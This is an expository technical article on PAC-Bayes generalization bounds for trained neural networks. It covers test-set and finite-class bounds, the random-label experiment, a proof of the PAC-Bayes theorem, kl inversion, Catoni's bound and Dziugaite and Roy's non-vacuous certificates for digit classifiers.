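# Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for trained neural networks and what they certify

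## What a generalization bound says and when it says nothing

A generalization bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on how often a predictor will err on new data, given how it did on data already in hand. Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the network does well on a collection of examples. A network with enough weights can do this by memorizing the examples, so doing well on them doesn't guarantee that it will do well on new data. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") are a family of generalization bounds that dates from the late 1990s. They combine a network's error on its training data with a measure of how far training moved it from a choice fixed beforehand. For networks with more weights than training examples, bounds of every family used to come out above 100% error, which is uninformative because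 no error rate can exceed 100%. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed what they believed to be the first informative bounds for such networks, using randomized versions of networks that classify handwritten digits. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that there are now informative bounds for models with billions of weights.

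### Risk, samples and the meaning of "95%"

A predictor h assigns a label to every possible input, and a loss function scores its outputs. Classification usually uses the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk R(h) is the expected loss on a fresh example from the distribution that produced the data; with zero-one loss, this is the probability of an error. We can't compute the risk because we don't know the distribution, but we can compute the empirical risk r(h), which is the average loss over the n examples we have. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) gives the example of a forecaster that always predicts "no rain". If it rained on 38 of the 100 days on record, the forecaster's empirical risk is 0.38, but its risk could be 0.5.

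Drawing a conclusion about R(h) from r(h) requires an assumption about where the examples come from. The standard assumption is that the sample is i.i.d., meaning that its examples are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution, which will also supply the new examples. Langford calls this the only unverifiable assumption in the theory, and every result depends on it. Even his weather example satisfies it only roughly, since a wet Tuesday makes a wet Wednesday more likely. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, treat it as a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. A bound computed on digits from one town's mail gives no guarantee in another town where people write their sevens differently.

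A typical bound then gives a number, here called a certificate, that R(h) does not exceed with probability 95%. This probability is over the random draw of the sample. If a thousand laboratories each collected 10,000 images from the same source and computed a certificate for the same network by the same formula, on average at most 50 would get a number below the true risk, and no laboratory could tell from its own data whether it was one of them. The 95% is therefore not the share of future inputs that the network will get right. The certificate also guarantees nothing about any single input, because risk is an average. A network with a risk of 2% may fail every time on one rare kind of image if that kind makes up no more than 2% of all inputs.

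### The held-out test bound

The simplest certificate comes from examples that played no part in choosing the predictor. Engineers set n examples aside, train the network on the rest, and count its errors on the ones they set aside. Since h was already final before anyone looked at these examples, each of them is like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "error" with probability R(h). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits how misleading such a run of tosses can be. For any margin s, the probability that R(h) exceeds r(h) + s is at most exp(−2ns²). Setting this equal to δ, the failure probability one is willing to accept, and solving for s gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

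R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

The bound does not depend on the number of weights or on how the network was trained. Its margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful when errors are rare. It allows for as much random variation as a fair coin would show, and the error count of a good classifier varies much less than that. The Chernoff bound adapts to the error rate. It replaces the plain difference between r and R by a divergence between two coins,

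kl(r‖R) = r ln(r/R) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − R)),

and with probability at least 1 − δ this divergence is at most ln(1/δ)/n whenever R exceeds r. One solves numerically for the largest R that satisfies the inequality. Better still is to skip the approximation and use the binomial distribution itself, which describes the number of errors exactly. The certificate is then the largest error rate p at which a count as low as the observed one would still have probability δ or more. For zero-one loss no test set bound is tighter, as Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, note.

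For example, one of Dziugaite and Roy's networks, with a single hidden layer of 600 units and 471,000 weights, sorts handwritten digits into two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. It misclassified 1.8% of 10,000 test images. At δ = 0.05, the upper bound on its risk is 3.0% by the Hoeffding form, 2.15% by the Chernoff form, and 2.03% by the exact binomial calculation. Every form is much looser with small samples. For the forecaster with 38 errors in 100 days, Langford calculates a two-sided 90% interval of 0.30 to 0.47 by the exact method and 0.26 to 0.50 by the square-root formula.

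The drawback of a test-set bound is that the network cannot learn from the test examples. This hardly matters with tens of thousands of digits, but Langford observes that for some learning problems the missing examples make the difference between perfect prediction and random guessing. A bound computed on the training data would leave every example available for training.

### Why training data need a different formula

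The Hoeffding formula fails on training data because the predictor is no longer independent of the examples. Suppose that 1,000 predictors all guess at random between two labels, so each has a risk of exactly 50%, and someone tests them all on the same ten examples and keeps the best. Each predictor has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so the chance that at least one does is about 62%. At δ = 0.05, the formula certifies a risk of at most 39% for a predictor with no errors and at most 49% for a predictor with one error. Both certificates are false, since the true risk is 50%. The best of the 1,000 almost always makes at most one error, so the formula is almost always wrong here, although it would hold at least 95% of the time for a predictor chosen before seeing the examples.

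The repair is to make the bound hold for all the candidates at once. Let H be a finite class of predictors, fixed before the data arrive, and let |H| be their number. For each one separately, the probability that its empirical risk understates its risk by more than s is at most exp(−2ns²). The probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, |H| exp(−2ns²). Setting that sum equal to δ and solving for s as before, one finds that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H,

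R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

This bound holds for whichever predictor the training picks, by any method. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) attributes the new term, ln|H|, to having to learn which of the predictors is best. For the thousand guessers, the certificate becomes 70%, which is correct but useless. With more data, the term adds surprisingly little to the bound, because it grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. On 55,000 examples, searching through a million predictors raises the margin from 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points.

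A test set needs the same correction once people reuse it. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists the worry that researchers may overfit to their benchmarks over time. If a team compares 1,000 finished networks on the same 10,000 images and reports the best, the Hoeffding margin has to rise from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points. That figure assumes that all 1,000 networks existed before anyone saw a score. If the team designs each new network in response to the last one's scores, correcting for the number of networks is no longer enough.

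### Counting parameters, and the random-label experiment

For a neural network, the obvious class H is the set of all networks with the same architecture, one for each setting of the weights. Storing each of the digit classifier's 471,000 weights in 32 bits allows 2 to the power of 15 million different settings. With the 55,000 training examples that Dziugaite and Roy used, the finite-class bound then limits the error rate to about 975%. This bound is vacuous because no predictor's error rate can exceed 100%. Even at one bit per weight, the limit is above 170%. Bringing the margin under 100% would require using only about a third of a bit per weight.

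Classical theory also measures the size of a class, even an infinite one, by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which its members can assign every possible pattern of two labels. Neural networks are commonly built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved that the VC dimension of such a network is at most of the order of W·L·log W, where W is the number of weights and L the number of layers, and that some networks come close to this limit. For the digit classifier, the best known upper bound was 26 million. The true value could be far smaller, but the VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least the number of weights, which here is more than eight times the number of examples.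 According to Dziugaite and Roy, 72 units in the first layer are enough to make bounds based on VC dimension vacuous on these images.

This count may include networks that training would never produce. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting the weights in small steps that reduce the error, reaches only a small, well-behaved part of the class. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and then trained them again after replacing every label with a random one. An Inception network with 1.6 million weights fitted the training labels perfectly both times. Its test accuracy was 86% with the true labels and 10%, the level of guessing, with the random ones. Both runs used the same architecture, optimizer and settings,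 and training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On the much larger ImageNet collection, a network learned 95% of a million random labels from 1,000 categories. The usual methods of preventing overfitting did not explain the good result on true labels, since random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights together raised test accuracy only from 86% to 89%.

A bound that depends only on the architecture, the training method, the images and the number of examples has the same value whether the labels are true or random. It must hold for the random labels, where training and test error differ by 90 percentage points, so it cannot guarantee a smaller gap for the true ones. This limits bounds based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity or uniform stability. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit random labels on the given inputs, and it is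 close to its maximum here. Uniform stability measures how much replacing one example can change what the algorithm produces, and it does not depend on the labels either. Dziugaite and Roy saw the same contrast in their digit classifier, which reached 0.1% training error and 1.8% test error on the true labels, but 0.7% and 50.8% on random labels. The VC bound is 26 million in both cases.

The classical theorems still hold. As Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, they give a guarantee for the worst possible distribution, and a network can do well on the distributions that arise in practice without that guarantee. But an informative bound has to depend on the particular network that training found. The finite-class bound can be adapted to do this, because its derivation doesn't require the failure probability δ to be split equally among the candidates. In Langford's more general version, each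 predictor h gets a share P(h) of δ, fixed before the data arrive, and ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H|. A network with a large share then has a small margin, however many others the class contains. The PAC-Bayes theorem extends the idea from single predictors to distributions over the weights.

### A guarantee or an explanation

One thing people want from a bound is a guarantee they can rely on before using a network. When examples are plentiful, a held-out test is hard to beat for this purpose, and it has the advantage of not depending on how the network works internally. The 2.03% certificate would be just as valid for a lookup table that made the same 180 mistakes. But as Alquier remarks, a certificate of 12% does not show whether a larger sample would improve on it or whether the class contains nothing better.

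A bound might also help explain why a network that could have memorized random labels does well on real ones. A held-out test can't explain this, because it only measures the success that needs explaining. Dziugaite and Roy set a minimum standard for such explanations. If someone proposes, for example, that gradient descent generalizes because it favours networks with small weights, the argument is incomplete until a theorem leads from small weights to an error limit below 100% for networks and samples of realistic size. A vacuous bound therefore cannot complete the explanation, and researchers dispute whether a non-vacuous one does. Wilson holds that PAC-Bayes and related bounds already account for the behaviour of deep networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds are tight only if the learning problem happens to suit the choice made in advance, and that this match still needs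 to be explained.

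## The PAC-Bayes inequality and how it yields a number

Langford's bound gives each predictor h a share P(h) of the failure probability. When a network's weights can vary continuously, a typical P gives each individual setting of the weights a share of zero, which makes the bound's ln(1/P(h)) term infinite. A region of settings can still have a positive share, so PAC-Bayes bounds certify a distribution over predictors instead of a single predictor.

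### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

The theorem involves two distributions over the class H. We fix the prior, P, without looking at the data on which we compute the bound, and we can choose any posterior, Q, after seeing those data. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but P need not express anyone's beliefs and Q need not follow from Bayes' rule. With a badly chosen prior, the certificate is large but still valid.

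For a neural network, Q is a distribution over the weights. It defines a stochastic network, which draws new weights from Q for each prediction. The network's risk, R(Q), is the average of R(h) over predictors h drawn from Q, and its empirical risk, r(Q), is the average of r(h) over the same distribution.

The KL divergence measures how far the posterior is from the prior:

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ ln( Q(h)/P(h) ) ],

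where E_Q means the average over predictors drawn from Q, and Q(h) and P(h) are densities if the weights are continuous. The divergence is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. It is infinite if Q gives positive probability to a region that P rules out.

Suppose Q contains only the predictors in some region, in the same proportions as P, and that region has prior probability f. Then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/f). If the region is a single member h of a finite class H, the divergence is the familiar ln(1/P(h)), which equals ln|H| when P is uniform. When many neighbouring settings of the weights do about equally well on the data, Q can cover all of them, which makes f larger and the divergence smaller.

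### The theorem and its origins

Fix a prior P and a failure probability δ, and draw an i.i.d. sample of n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following inequality holds for all posteriors Q at once:

kl( r(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n.

The lower-case kl on the left is the divergence between two coins from the Chernoff bound. It compares two error rates, whereas the capital KL on the right compares two distributions over predictors. If Q equals P, so that nothing has been learned from the data, the inequality is the Chernoff bound for held-out data with an extra ln(2√n) in the numerator.

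The theorem took about seven years to reach this form. Alquier traces the approach to John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson's 1997 analysis of a Bayesian estimator. David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in 1998 and 1999, initially for finite or countable classes and then for general ones. His bounds limited the difference between risk and empirical risk to a square-root term. John Langford and Matthias Seeger introduced the kl form in 2001. An early version had ln(2n) in the numerator and n − 1 in the denominator. *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2013), first circulated in 2004, replaced these with ln(2√n) and n. Maurer called the improvement "not spectacular", but with 10,000 examples, a limit that the older form guarantees with a failure probability of 1 in 100 holds with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 under the newer one. Olivier Catoni developed a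 related family of bounds in the same years, most fully in a 2007 monograph.

### The proof

The proof begins with a fact about any two distributions. For any function φ that assigns a number to each predictor,

E_Q[φ(h)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[ e^φ(h) ].

This is the change-of-measure inequality. It replaces an average over Q, which depends on the data, with an average over P, which does not. To derive it, rewrite the average over P as an average over Q in which each predictor has the weight P(h)/Q(h):

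E_P[ e^φ(h) ] ≥ E_Q[ e^φ(h) · P(h)/Q(h) ].

The two sides are equal unless Q leaves out some predictors that P includes. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the logarithm of the right side is at least E_Q[φ(h)] − KL(Q‖P). Rearranging gives the inequality. For the theorem, let φ(h) = n·kl(r(h)‖R(h)), which is n times the divergence between h's empirical risk and its risk.

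The next step passes from individual predictors to the stochastic network. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Since kl is convex in its two arguments taken together, n·kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) is at most the average of n·kl(r(h)‖R(h)) over Q. Combining this with the change of measure gives

n·kl( r(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln M, where M = E_P[ e^( n·kl(r(h)‖R(h)) ) ].

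This inequality is true for every sample and every posterior, but we can't compute M because it contains the unknown risks.

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative random variable exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. M is nonnegative and varies only with the draw of the sample, so with probability at least 1 − δ it is at most E_S[M]/δ, where E_S is the average over random draws of the sample.

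It remains to show that E_S[M] is at most 2√n. M is an average over predictors drawn from P, so E_S[M] averages over both samples and predictors. Because we fixed P without looking at the sample, we can swap the order, holding a predictor h fixed and averaging over samples first. This swap is the only step that requires P to be independent of the sample. If P could depend on the sample, it could put all its weight on a predictor that had memorized the sample and guesses on everything else. In a two-label problem where new examples rarely match memorized ones, such a predictor has an empirical risk of 0 and a risk of about 1/2, so M would be about 2ⁿ for every sample.

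The i.i.d. assumption enters when we average over samples for a fixed h. It implies that the number of errors k follows the binomial distribution, so that k errors have probability C(n,k)·Rᵏ(1 − R)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where R is short for R(h) and C(n,k) counts the ways to choose k examples out of n. When h makes k errors, the exponential inside M equals (k/n)ᵏ(1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ divided by Rᵏ(1 − R)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying the two cancels the unknown risk, and for any R strictly between 0 and 1,

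E_S[ e^( n·kl(r(h)‖R(h)) ) ] = Σ C(n,k)·(k/n)ᵏ(1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to n.

Each term in this sum is the probability that a predictor with risk k/n makes exactly k errors. No term can exceed 1, so the sum is at most n + 1, which is enough to prove a version of the theorem with ln((n + 1)/δ) in the numerator. Maurer used Stirling's formula to show that the sum lies between √n and 2√n when n is at least 8, and Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, extended the upper bound to smaller samples by checking each case. Replacing M with 2√n/δ and dividing by n completes the proof.

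Maurer also showed that the exponential average is largest when every loss is either 0 or 1, so the theorem covers any loss between 0 and 1, not only error counts. *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (Catoni, 2007) weakens the assumption of one unchanging distribution and requires only that the examples be independent. But the risk then means the average error rate over the distributions that produced the sample, so such a certificate does not extend to a new source of data either.

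### Training by minimizing the bound

The bound can fail only if M is unusually large, and M is the same for every posterior, so the guarantee holds for all Q at once. A researcher can look at the data, evaluate the right side for a million posteriors, choose each one based on earlier results, and keep the best without correcting δ. Using a held-out test set this way would require a correction.

The bound can therefore serve as the training objective. Minimizing it means balancing r(Q), which is low when the posterior concentrates on predictors that fit the sample, against KL(Q‖P), which is low when the posterior stays close to the prior. For the simple objective r(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ, with λ a positive constant, the exact solution is the Gibbs posterior, whose density at h is proportional to P(h)·e^(−λr(h)). With λ close to zero it barely differs from the prior, and as λ grows it concentrates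 on the predictors with the fewest errors. For large networks this distribution is too complicated to use directly. Dziugaite and Roy instead searched among normal distributions over the weights for one with a low bound.

Only Q can be chosen after seeing the data. Someone who tries ten priors and reports the best certificate has to divide δ among them, and dividing it equally adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the numerator.

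### Inverting the binary kl

The theorem limits a divergence, and a certificate has to limit the risk itself. The conversion is easiest to follow with numbers. For a stochastic version of the digit classifier with 471,000 weights, Dziugaite and Roy report an empirical risk of 0.028 and a KL divergence of 5,144, with n = 55,000. At δ = 0.05, ln(2√n) is 6.15 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00, so the right side of the inequality is

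(5,144 + 6.15 + 3.00) / 55,000 = 0.0937.

The certificate is the largest R for which kl(0.028‖R) does not exceed 0.0937. As R rises from 0.028 towards 1, this divergence rises steadily from zero to infinity, so it passes 0.0937 exactly once. Trying a few values locates the crossing:

| Candidate risk R | kl(0.028‖R) |
|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.0392 |
| 0.150 | 0.0834 |
| 0.160 | 0.0931 |
| 0.161 | 0.0940 |
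| 0.200 | 0.1342 |

The crossing lies between 0.160 and 0.161. Newton's method, which Dziugaite and Roy used, finds it quickly by following the slope of the curve. Starting from 0.2444, it gives 0.1672, then 0.1607, then 0.1606. The certificate is therefore 16.1%. Dziugaite and Roy also obtained 0.161, from a slightly different version of the theorem and at 96.5% confidence.

The equation also has a solution below the empirical risk, and this solution is a lower bound on the true risk. It is only 0.04% in this example, but the upper and lower bounds can be closer together. For an empirical risk of 30%, a KL divergence of 5 and 1,000 examples, Germain and colleagues calculate that the true risk lies between 23.3% and 37.3% with 95% confidence.

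A formula that needs no numerical search follows from Pinsker's inequality, which states that kl(r‖R) is at least 2(r − R)². Writing c for the right side of the theorem, one gets

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √(c/2).

For the digit classifier this gives 0.028 + 0.216, or 24.4%. That is more than eight percentage points looser than the exact inversion, for the same reason that Hoeffding's inequality is weak when errors are rare. The difference is greatest when the network makes no errors on the sample. The exact inversion is then R ≤ 1 − e^(−c), which is close to c when c is small. With c = 0.0937, that is 8.9%, against 21.6% for the square root. If the KL divergence stayed the same as the sample grew, the exact form would shrink roughly as 1/n and the square root only as 1/√n.

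The square-root form is still useful during training. When c is very large, the inverted bound stays near 100% and barely changes with the weights, so its gradient is too small to guide training. The square-root bound continues to rise past 100% and always has a usable gradient. Dziugaite and Roy trained with the square-root form and computed the final certificate by inversion.

Nearly all of the 0.0937 comes from the KL divergence, which is 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits. Spread over 471,000 weights, that is 0.016 bits per weight, far below the third of a bit at which the finite-class bound starts to become informative. The divergence is this small because the posterior leaves most weights almost as uncertain as the prior did.

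### Catoni's bound

Catoni's bound follows from the same four steps with a different function in place of kl. For a constant β > 0 that we fix in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all posteriors at once,

R(Q) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −β·r(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n ) ] / (1 − e^(−β)).

This formula gives the certificate directly, without a numerical search, and it contains no ln(2√n). The function that replaces kl(r‖R) in the proof is

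C_β(r, R) = −ln( 1 − R(1 − e^(−β)) ) − βr.

For zero-one loss, the average of e^(n·C_β) over samples is exactly 1. This is because the average of e^(−βk) over a binomial number of errors k is (1 − R(1 − e^(−β)))ⁿ, and the first term of C_β cancels this factor. Catoni's form therefore has 1 in place of the kl form's 2√n, and since the logarithm of 1 is zero, this constant adds nothing to the bound.

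The drawback is that the theorem requires β to be fixed before training, but the best β depends on r(Q) and KL(Q‖P), which are known only afterwards. With the digit classifier's numbers, β = 1 gives a certificate of 18.1% and β = 4 gives 18.9%. The best value, about 1.89, gives 16.05%, very slightly below the 16.06% of the kl form. The two nearly agree because, for any r and any larger R, the maximum of C_β(r, R) over β is exactly kl(r‖R). Catoni's bound at its best β is thus the kl bound without the ln(2√n) term.

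The usual remedy is to list several values of β beforehand and divide δ among them. A list of 100 values adds ln 100, or 4.6, to the numerator, which is less than the 6.15 that the kl form adds in this example. Alquier notes that if each value on the list is a fixed multiple of the one before, the added term grows only like ln ln n. With tens of thousands of examples, the two bounds differ mostly in convenience. The kl form has no constant to set, while the Gibbs posterior exactly minimizes Catoni's form.

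### The limits of this proof

Pascal Germain and three co-authors showed in 2009 that the same argument works with any convex function Δ(r, R) in place of kl. The term 2√n is then replaced by a proven upper bound on the average of e^(nΔ). Since kl and C_β are only two of infinitely many choices, another function might give a much tighter bound. Foong and colleagues investigated how much tighter it could be.

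They found that for any given sample, prior and posterior, no convex function gives a smaller certificate than Catoni's bound with the best β. As explained above, that certificate is the largest R for which

kl( r(Q) ‖ R ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ] / n.

Replacing kl with a larger function Δ would tighten the certificate if nothing else changed, but it also increases the average of e^(nΔ), which loosens the certificate. Foong and colleagues proved that this loosening is always at least as large as the gain.

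The proof does not allow us to choose β after seeing the sample, so the displayed inequality has not been proved to be a valid bound, though Langford conjectured in 2002 that it is one. Even so, if we fix Δ before drawing the sample, as we must, the average certificate over samples cannot be lower than the average of this conjectured one. For the digit classifier, the conjectured certificate is 16.05%, so on these numbers no choice of Δ could improve the proven 16.06% by more than about 0.01 percentage points. Any substantial improvement has to come from a lower empirical risk, a smaller KL divergence or more data.

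The choice matters more in small samples. With 30 examples, the term ln(2√n)/n adds 0.08 to the right side, nearly as much as the entire right side in the digit example. A fixed β can do even worse if the KL divergence varies a lot from sample to sample. Foong and colleagues give a case with 30 examples in which the empirical risk is always 1/2 and the KL divergence is either 1 or 100, with equal probability. The best fixed β gives an average certificate of 94.3%. The kl form gives 83.6% because it adapts to each sample.

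Foong and colleagues left two problems open in 2021. The first was whether some convex function Δ always attains the conjectured bound. They trained small neural networks to represent Δ and came very close to that bound in several simulated cases. The second was whether any PAC-Bayes bound reduces to the exact binomial test bound when the posterior equals the prior. No bound from this proof can do that, since even the conjectured one reduces only to the looser Chernoff bound. The difference matters when comparing PAC-Bayes bounds with held-out tests on small samples.

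Maurer had identified Markov's inequality as the loosest step in the proof. He constructed a case in which the other inequalities are nearly tight, and concluded that removing the √n, if possible, would require a completely different approach. Some bounds shrink or eliminate the logarithmic term by multiplying the KL divergence by a constant greater than 1, but for a neural network this loosens the bound. In the digit example, even a factor of 1.01 would add 51 to the numerator and save only 6.

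Later work has mostly changed the ingredients of the proof. Some researchers replace the change-of-measure inequality with one based on another divergence, such as Rényi's, and others replace the limit on the exponential average. Ilya Tolstikhin and Yevgeny Seldin added an estimate of the variance of the losses, which helps when the losses vary little. Seldin and other colleagues handled examples that are not independent by using martingales, a tool for sequences in which each step may depend on earlier ones. There are also versions for unbounded losses, for a single predictor drawn from the posterior, and for majority votes, where the bound accounts for how often two predictors err together. Other work relaxes the requirement that the prior be independent of the data. Catoni's localization technique uses a prior that favours predictors with low risk, then uses the data to bound the unknown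 KL divergence. Dziugaite and Roy later allowed the prior to depend on the sample under differential privacy, a condition that limits how much any one example can influence the prior, but this makes the bound somewhat larger.

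## Optimizing a distribution over the weights

A single trained network has an infinite KL divergence from a continuous prior, but a distribution around its weights can have a small one. One way to find such a distribution is to place a Gaussian around the trained weights and widen it until the fall in KL divergence no longer offsets the rise in error.

If the prior and posterior are both normal and treat the weights as independent, the KL divergence is a sum of separate costs, one for each weight. Suppose the prior for one weight has mean w₀ and variance σ², and the posterior has mean w and variance s. The cost of that weight, in nats, is

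½ [ (w − w₀)²/σ² + s/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s) ].

Moving the mean by one prior standard deviation adds half a nat to the KL divergence, and moving it by ten adds 50. Narrowing the posterior adds much less. If the mean stays fixed, the KL divergence is 1.8 nats for a posterior with a tenth of the prior's standard deviation and 4.1 nats for one with a hundredth.

### Noisy weights before 2017

The idea of training a distribution over the weights is older than PAC-Bayes theory. In 1993, Hinton and van Camp used it in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* to limit the information in a network's weights. They imagined a sender who knows the inputs and correct outputs of the training examples and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender transmits a network's weights and then its errors, from which the receiver can work out the correct outputs. The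 best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

Precise weights take many bits to send, but the sender can choose them at random from a posterior Q. Once the receiver has the correct outputs, he can run the same learning algorithm, reconstruct Q and recover the random bits that the sender used to choose the weights. Subtracting these bits from the number sent for the weights leaves exactly KL(Q‖P) on average, where P is the distribution that the sender and receiver agreed to use for coding the weights. Minimizing the net message length therefore means minimizing a measure of error plus a KL divergence, as in PAC-Bayes.

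Hinton and van Camp trained a network with 521 weights to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules from only 105 examples. On 420 test molecules, its squared error was 0.286 times that of always guessing the average. This ratio was 0.967 without the penalty and 0.317 with a conventional penalty on large weights. However, the shortest message came from a useless network whose weights contained almost no information and whose output was always close to the average. They called this "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of applying it. To avoid this solution, they started the penalty at 5% of its full value and raised it gradually. They didn't compute a bound on the risk, and their P would not have been a valid PAC-Bayes prior because they fitted it to the training data.

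In *(Not) Bounding the True Error* (2001), Langford and Caruana used a similar distribution to compute certificates. They trained a network in the usual way. Then, for each weight, they held the others fixed and searched for the noise variance that lowered training accuracy by a set amount, either one or five percentage points. Since adding noise to all the weights at once lowers accuracy further, they multiplied all the variances by a common factor that brought the total loss of accuracy back to the same target. Their prior had a mean of zero and a variance chosen from a list, with δ divided among the entries.

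They trained networks with only two hidden units, using 100 examples of an artificial problem and 200 examples of a real one. The certificates were below 100%, whereas the best bound they knew for ordinary networks was two to three orders of magnitude higher. The certificates also roughly indicated when to stop training. On both problems the certificate was lowest after about 12,000 presentations of examples, while the true error was lowest after about 6,000 on one and 18,000 on the other.

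Dziugaite and Roy explain why this sensitivity analysis does not work for modern networks. When a network has hundreds of thousands of weights, changing one of them often has a negligible effect on the training error. Testing the weights one at a time therefore makes them all seem able to tolerate a lot of noise, and it can't identify which large groups of weights matter when they change together.

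### Gradient descent on the bound

Dziugaite and Roy replaced the weight-by-weight search, using gradient descent on the bound to adjust all the variances together. They first trained ordinary networks to near-perfect accuracy on the two-group digit problem, then used each network's weights as starting values for the posterior means.

They centred the prior on the random initial weights. This is legitimate because those weights don't depend on the data. It also makes the divergence much smaller, because the weights' contribution then depends only on how far training moved them. Their initial weights had a standard deviation of about 0.035. Under a prior centred on zero, with the variance of 0.0025 at which their optimization began, 471,000 such weights would add about 118,000 nats to the divergence before any training. That is more than twenty times the divergence they reported for a network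 of this size.

No single prior variance suits every network, so they chose the variance from a list of values, 0.1·e^(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each about 1% smaller than the one before. The j-th value received a share 6/(π²j²) of δ, and these shares add up to one. A variance of 0.0025 corresponds to j of about 370, and choosing it after seeing the data adds only about 12 nats to the numerator of the bound.

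Gradient descent also needs a smooth objective, but the number of errors changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. They therefore replaced the zero-one loss during training with a scaled logistic loss, log₂(1 + e^(−ŷy)), where y is the correct label, +1 or −1, and ŷ is the network's output. This loss is smooth and never lower than the zero-one loss. They added the square-root form of the PAC-Bayes penalty to the average loss. At each step they drew one set of weights from the posterior, calculated the gradient there, and adjusted the posterior means, the posterior variances and the prior variance. After 200,000 steps, they rounded the prior variance to a value on the list.

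The final certificate uses the zero-one loss. Because r(Q) is an average over infinitely many settings of the weights, they estimated it by Monte Carlo sampling, averaging the training errors of 150,000 settings drawn from the posterior. A Chernoff bound then gave an upper limit on r(Q) that holds with 99% probability and is only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points above the estimate. They put this limit into the inverted kl bound with δ = 0.025. The failure probabilities of 1% and 2.5% add up to 3.5%, so the certificates hold with 96.5% probability.

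### The certificates

Dziugaite and Roy applied the procedure to six networks trained on true labels and one trained on random labels. The errors below are for the stochastic networks.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Training error | Test error | KL divergence | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 2.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1 of 1,200 | 943,000 | 2.7% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
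| 2 of 300 | 326,000 | 2.7% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 2 of 600 | 832,000 | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 2 of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 2.9% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 3 of 600 | 1,193,000 | 2.7% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 1 of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 11.2% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous (1.352) |

All six certificates for true labels are well below the 50% error rate of guessing, but about five to six times the test error. They do not grow in proportion to network size. The largest network has seven times as many weights as the smallest, but only 1.5 times the divergence. The certificates are a poor guide to which network is best. The network with three hidden layers had the lowest test error, both as a stochastic network and as the ordinary network it came from, but it had the second-worst certificate.

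The 1.352 for random labels is the square-root penalty alone, without the training error. No valid certificate could have been much below 50%, because no classifier can predict random labels better than chance. The procedure could in principle have found a certificate just above 50% by returning the posterior to the prior, which would have reduced the divergence to zero. But gradient descent started from a network that had memorized the labels, and it didn't move the posterior all the way back to the prior.

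### Flat regions of the loss

The size of the divergence depends on how much noise the trained weights can tolerate. Take the simple objective r(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ and suppose that the loss curves upwards around a weight's trained value with second derivative h. Noise of variance s in that weight raises the average loss by about hs/2. Setting the derivative of the whole objective with respect to s to zero gives the best variance:

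1/s = 1/σ² + λh.

If the loss is flat in this direction, h is zero and the weight keeps the full variance of the prior, so its variance adds nothing to the KL divergence. The weights attached to the corner pixels of a digit image are an example, since those pixels are almost always blank. If the loss is steeply curved, the variance has to be small, which increases the KL divergence.

A flat minimum is a solution surrounded by a large region of weights with similarly low error. Researchers suggested in the 1990s that flat minima generalize well because their weights can be specified with low precision. PAC-Bayes turns this suggestion into an error bound, provided that the region is also close to the prior. For the network with 471,000 weights, the total divergence was only as large as it would be if every mean had stayed at its initial value and each standard deviation were about 10% smaller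 than the prior's. For the network that memorized random labels, the divergence was 39 times as large, and the noise in the weights still raised the training error from 0.7% to 11.2%.

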